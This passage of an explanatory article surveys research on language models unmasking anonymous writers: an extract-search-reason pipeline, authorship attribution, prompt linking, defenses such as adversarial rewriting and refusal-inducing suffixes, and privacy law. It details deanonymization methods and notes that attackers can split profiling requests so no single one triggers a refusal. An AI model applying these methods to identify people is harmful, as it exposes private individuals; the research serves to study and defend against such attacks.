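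1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a summary of revealing details, such as their job, interests and past employers.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the leading candidates and picks the likeliest match, or none.
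4. **Calibrate.** Each match receives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only those above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong matches but misses more people.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages.

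| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning stage. The older method was designed for film ratings, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. But when the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they had discussed in different communities, it still found nobody at 99% precision, while the new method found 2.8% of users. People who had written about more films were easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between their two sets of posts and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

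### When the person may not be in the pool

Everyone in the LinkedIn test had an account among the candidates. A real attacker will often search for people who have none, and any match for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the resulting precision:

Precision = π·T / (π·T + π·W + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of the people searched for who are in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the attacker matches correctly, and W is the share matched to the wrong account. F is the false alarm rate, the share of people outside the pool for whom the attacker returns a match.

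Suppose a hypothetical attack has T at 50% and both W and F at 2%. If everyone searched for is in the pool, its precision is 0.50 / 0.52, or 96%. If only one in a hundred is, the same attack's precision falls to 20%. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are in the pool, and the attack matches 50 of them correctly and two incorrectly. It also returns 198 false matches for the other 9,900, so only 50 of its 250 matches are right.

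An attacker can compensate for rare matches by accepting only those with higher confidence. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one search in 10,000 has a match in the pool, recall is at least 9% at 90% precision. They measured this with simpler versions of the attack on Reddit histories they split into an earlier and a later part.

According to the formula, the attack could achieve this result at 9% recall only if it produced at most about one false alarm per million people outside the pool. The test included only 5,000 such people, so it could not measure a rate that low. A single false alarm among them would imply a precision of about 4%. The most confident matches were very reliable in the test, but the figure for one match in 10,000 is an extrapolation.

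The choice of test subjects also favors the attacker. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and probably reveal more in their posts than someone who is. When a test instead splits one account's history in two, the halves are likely to be more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the false alarm rate should still hold for ordinary users, since a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them.

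### Recognizing an author from a single text

The attacks described so far mostly use the content of a person's posts, such as facts, interests and opinions. Authorship attribution, the task of identifying a text's writer, can also use style, such as punctuation, spelling, sentence structure and the frequency of common words. People may therefore remain identifiable if they hide their job and home town but keep a recognizable style, or if they disguise their style but keep writing about the same unusual subjects.

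The content of a scientific paper can reveal who wrote it, even under double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to choose its author from five researchers in the same field. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers who judged five papers each were right only 11% of the time, which is below chance and therefore a poor baseline for the model. The model's task became much easier when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, which suggests that it relied heavily on subject matter.

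Newer models can identify writers without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or samples of anyone's writing. One dataset contained 15,136 reviews written for the 2020 ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The conference had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier, and 5% for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

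Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same community over the past year, and 2% for users with no earlier activity there. It was 79% in the programming forum r/cpp and 13% in r/AskAnthropology.

An attacker can often tell which answers to trust from the model's confidence. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It also did better on longer texts, naming the right author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

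The models seem to use both style and content. When Fable 5.2 recognized a new story by the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation cited her fragmentary sentences and her theme of menace. In a small test on 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 guessed who might work on each topic. Its two guesses included an author for 12% of the papers when based on five keywords, and for 53% when based on the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author for 76%. The full text contains more subject matter as well as more style, so the last increase doesn't reflect style alone. Reviewers who cite their own work are especially easy to identify. Of 1,559 published reviews from other fields, 106 contained such a citation, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest.

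### Why little-known writers are harder to name

The ICML reviews were never public, so a model could not have memorized them together with the reviewers' names. To recognize a reviewer, it must have memorized something about that person from other writing, such as published papers, and then inferred that the same person wrote the review. A model that has never encountered a writer's work cannot name the writer, even if it can describe their habits and interests well.

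Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they gave the models each writer's name or username and asked them to rate how familiar it was. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and none by those it rated as unknown. Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers of 91 stories by people unknown to it. When Fable 5.2 had more time to reason, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit users who were slightly familiar to it, but stayed at 88 to 89% for those who were very familiar. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model identify writers who are slightly familiar to it, but rarely those who are unknown to it.

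This evidence is correlational, and well-known writers may also have more distinctive styles or subjects. Familiarity still predicted success among Reddit users who posted about equally often. Gloire and Mitra found little difference between senior and junior researchers, probably because their models had to choose from a list rather than recall a name.

The search method of Lermen and colleagues can also identify little-known people, because it can take facts about a person from a LinkedIn profile instead of the model's memory.

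### Linking anonymous prompts to their users

People who want to hide their identity from an AI company can send their prompts through an intermediary that removes account details and IP addresses, but the company still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match this text to earlier conversations from known customers. They converted the conversations into embeddings and looked for the closest ones.

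The attack identified about 50 to 75% of the known users of coding assistants when its threshold was set so that it wrongly matched 10% of people who were not past customers. A user counted as identified if the attack correctly linked even one of their conversations. There were only about 30 known coding-assistant users, and they may have been easy to link because programmers return to the same projects. Among 500 to 1,500 users of general chatbots, the attack identified up to about 10%. Automatically rewriting the prompts made little difference.

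For the general chatbot users, if half the people using the intermediary were past customers, the attack would identify up to 10% of them and wrongly match 10% of the others, so at least about half of its matches would be wrong. The company would need further evidence before relying on any single match, but it could use the list of matches to decide whom to examine more closely.

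## Defenses and the legal status of inferred data

Someone who wants to post online without revealing their home town or income can mask the obvious clues, as data holders do when they scrub a training set. Staab and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running the Reddit comments from their study through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft Azure. The software replaced each place, person, organization, event, date, age, number and sum of money it found with an asterisk. The researchers set it to mask anything it was more than 40% sure belonged to one of these categories, including words such as "husband". They then had GPT-4 infer the five attributes the software covered: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

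GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes, the effect depended on how hard the human labelers had found the deduction.

| Difficulty | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 41 points on the easiest cases, where writers often state the fact outright, and by 8 points on the hardest. But the hardest group had only 13 labels, so those 8 points amount to a single label. The second and third groups were much larger, and their losses, which were also smaller than the first group's, are better evidence that masking has less effect on harder cases. The fourth group is an exception, with a loss of 32 points. Its cases often depended on something a labeler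 had to look up, such as the name of a local event, and masking removes such names.

Masking software searches for certain kinds of words, but many revealing details contain none of them. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, date or organization, but the phrase refers to a performance at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so the writer probably lived there. To catch such a clue, an anonymizer must be able to make the same inference as the attacker's model.

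### Rewriting a text until a model can no longer guess

Staab, Vero and colleagues therefore used language models for the defense as well. Their method, adversarial anonymization, works in a loop:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer the chosen attributes, giving its reasons.
2. Another model receives the text and these inferences. It removes the revealing passages or makes them vaguer.
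3. The first model tries again on the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Both models see only the latest version of the text, so the inferring model cannot rely on clues that an earlier round removed.

On 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% after the Azure software masked it. Three rounds of rewriting lowered its accuracy to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the inferences, five rounds protected it less well than two rounds of the full loop.

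The rewritten texts were also much more usable. Fifty people judged 200 synthetic comments, half masked and half rewritten, and each comment received five ratings. Most raters considered the new version usable in an online conversation for 93% of the rewritten comments and 37% of the masked ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, readability averaged 0.89 for rewriting and 0.38 for masking. Preservation of meaning averaged 0.73 for rewriting and 0.47 for masking, but the rewriting score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

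Much of what GPT-4 could still infer was coarse. After three rounds, its accuracy was 46.1% on countries but only 1.3% on cities, compared with 24.6% on cities after masking. This makes writers harder to identify, because a city narrows the pool of candidates far more than a country does. Some guesses also rested on stereotypes. A model may guess that someone who posts about shades of lipstick is a woman, even after every mention of the writer's sex is removed, and removing that clue would mean changing the subject of the post.

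GPT-4 both rewrote the texts and served as the final attacker, so the texts had already gone through several rounds of correction against the model that tested them. Staab and colleagues report similar results with other attackers but offer no guarantee against a stronger model or one with background knowledge about the writer. Posts stay online while models improve, and an attacker in 2026 can use far better models than GPT-4.

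The writer also has to show the original text to the company that runs the anonymizer. A local model avoids this. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-4 as an anonymizer, but few people have a computer that can run it. *Look Twice before You Leap* warns that the loop is prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, in which the text loses too much of its usefulness. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this by training one small model to infer attributes, rewrite the text and judge the result.

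A writer can still be identifiable after their attributes are hidden. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the writers' styles while keeping the content. For unpublished peer reviews by six researchers, the rate at which Opus 5.5 and Argon correctly named the reviewer fell from about 41% to 15%. But of 34 stories by authors Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

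### Adding text that makes a model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-RPS, a system that combines rewriting with an attempt to make the attacker's model refuse. TRACE resembles the loop above, but it also gives the rewriting model a list of the words a small model attended to most when inferring the attribute.

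The RPS part appends a short string, or suffix, to the text. The suffix should make a model begin its answer with "I" and continue with a word such as "cannot". A search program scores each candidate suffix s as follows:

J(s) = log Pr[first token is "I"] + β · log Pr[second token expresses refusal | first token is "I"]

The weight β sets how much the second token counts. The program replaces a few tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if it raises the score. It works on the first token alone until "I" has a probability of 80%, then on both until the refusal token reaches 55%. The program needs the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens, so Yan and colleagues could use RPS on open models but not on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

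The table shows the accuracy of attacks on a set of synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as the rewriting model.

| Attacking model | No defense | TRACE only | TRACE-RPS | TRACE-RPS, attacker guesses after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | Not available | Not available |

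Accuracy also stayed below 5% for the open models on a second dataset. The last column is a fairer measure of what an attacker learns, because an attacker can still guess at random after a refusal. Against GPT-4o, TRACE alone left accuracy between 27% and 41%, depending on the dataset and the rewriting model. In the test shown here, it did no better than the earlier loop, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 25.7%.

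Most of the reduction to below 5% therefore comes from the suffix, which is also the easiest part to defeat. An attacker who notices a strange string at the end of a post can delete it before running the model. A suffix that the researchers optimized on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones, so the writer doesn't need to know exactly which model an attacker will use. But Qwen2.5, which follows instructions closely, tended to refuse at first and then answer anyway, so for that model the researchers searched for a suffix that produced a wrong answer instead. Together with rewriting, that suffix cut accuracy from 57.5% to about 5%.

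### How well people can protect themselves

These tools help only people who realize that a text reveals personal information. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 people in the United States about short synthetic comments, each of which let a model infer one of eight attributes. Each participant read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. Participants rated the right attribute as "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

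Someone could get 100% on this score by marking every attribute "very likely." A second score gave equal weight to ruling out the attributes that a model could not infer. On that score, random answers would give 0.40 and marking every attribute "very likely" would give 0.50. Participants averaged 0.58, so they had only a limited sense of what the comments revealed.

The researchers then told participants which attribute was exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Only 28% of the rewrites prevented the inference. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded in 50% of cases. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details in prompts, detected something in 78% of the comments. Among those, it prevented the inference in 24% when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms.

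Many participants changed the wording but kept the clue. One shortened a comment but left in "MBA", while another prevented the inference by replacing it with "my degree". When ChatGPT rewrote a comment about a ghost at the Munich Residenz, it called the building a famous palace but still mentioned the executed monarch, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented that inference by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

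In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it worked 63% of the time. The researchers had tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages can help compare strategies but don't estimate how often each succeeds in general.

Outside a survey, nobody tells a writer which attribute to hide, and a long posting history contains many clues at once. But people might take more care with their own secrets than with an invented person's. Even after learning what a model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of their four comments.

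### Why models rarely refuse

The companies that run the models could also have them refuse to profile people. In the 2023 Reddit study, refusal rates were 0% for the models from Meta and OpenAI, 2.8% for Anthropic's and 10.7% for Google's. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a safety filter unrelated to profiling may have caused them.

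Three years later, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often among the models they tested, but on fewer than 2% of texts. These models also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because they found too little evidence. Counting both refusals and "anonymous" answers, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of texts. The figures don't show whether refusals have become rarer since 2023, because models in the earlier study had to infer personal attributes of Reddit users, while those in the later one had to name the author of each text, and most of the texts were peer reviews.

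How often a model answers can depend more on the product people use to reach it than on the model itself. When Desai and colleagues sent 1,258 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they got no answer for 323 of them, compared with 14 through the developer API. *MultiPriv*, a test of vision-language models, found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o refused more often for some kinds of information than for others, and that refusal rates also varied between languages.

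Providers would also struggle to apply stricter refusals because a request to profile someone can look like ordinary work. The attack by Lermen and colleagues summarizes a set of posts, converts the summaries into embeddings, and ranks a list of candidates, and a recruiter or market researcher might ask for any of these steps. An attacker can also send the steps separately, so that no single request mentions identifying anyone. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block such attacks. They suggest that forums limit bulk downloads and detect automated collection of posts, which would at least make it harder to profile many people at once. Neither measure would stop someone from copying a single user's comments by hand, and providers can't refuse requests to an open model that someone runs on their own computer.

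### The legal status of inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, both on the similar definition in the GDPR's predecessor, suggest different answers to whether this includes conclusions about a person. In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis of their cases. The court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data but the analysis itself was not, partly because applicants could not check and correct it as they could the facts. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant asked for his exam script. The court held that even the examiner's comments were his personal data, since the term includes opinions and assessments that relate to a person.

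A chatbot company's note that a user probably has diabetes is closer to *Nowak*, because it is a claim about the user, who can say whether it is true. The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveals traits such as health, religion or sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), which concerned the online publication of declarations of interests in Lithuania, the court extended this protection to data that reveals such a trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Taken literally, the ruling could cover much ordinary text, because models can now deduce these traits from it.

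Even when an inference counts as personal data, people have little power to contest how a company reached it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people more control over the data a company collects than over the conclusions it draws. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and that the methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. One objection is that the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, so better enforcement might achieve much the same. Another is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets to justify their methods. A reliability test also wouldn't help people who object to accurate inferences about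 them, so the proposal's value to them depends on what counts as an acceptable basis.

California's consumer privacy law explicitly counts inferences that a business uses to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even those drawn from public information. The right to deletion is narrower and covers only information that the business collected from the consumer.

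The EU is revising its rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person, partly in response to a court ruling on pseudonymized data, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. At that point the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before the final negotiations can begin.

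These laws give people some recourse against a company that stores profiles. A person in the EU can ask for a copy of their data, demand corrections and object to its use for advertising, and regulators can fine a company that ignores these requests. But people can only use these rights if they know who holds the profile, and a stranger who pastes someone's posts into a model has no reason to tell that person. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities. Publishing the resulting profile online would generally fall outside that exemption, but the person it describes would still have to find out who the stranger was.
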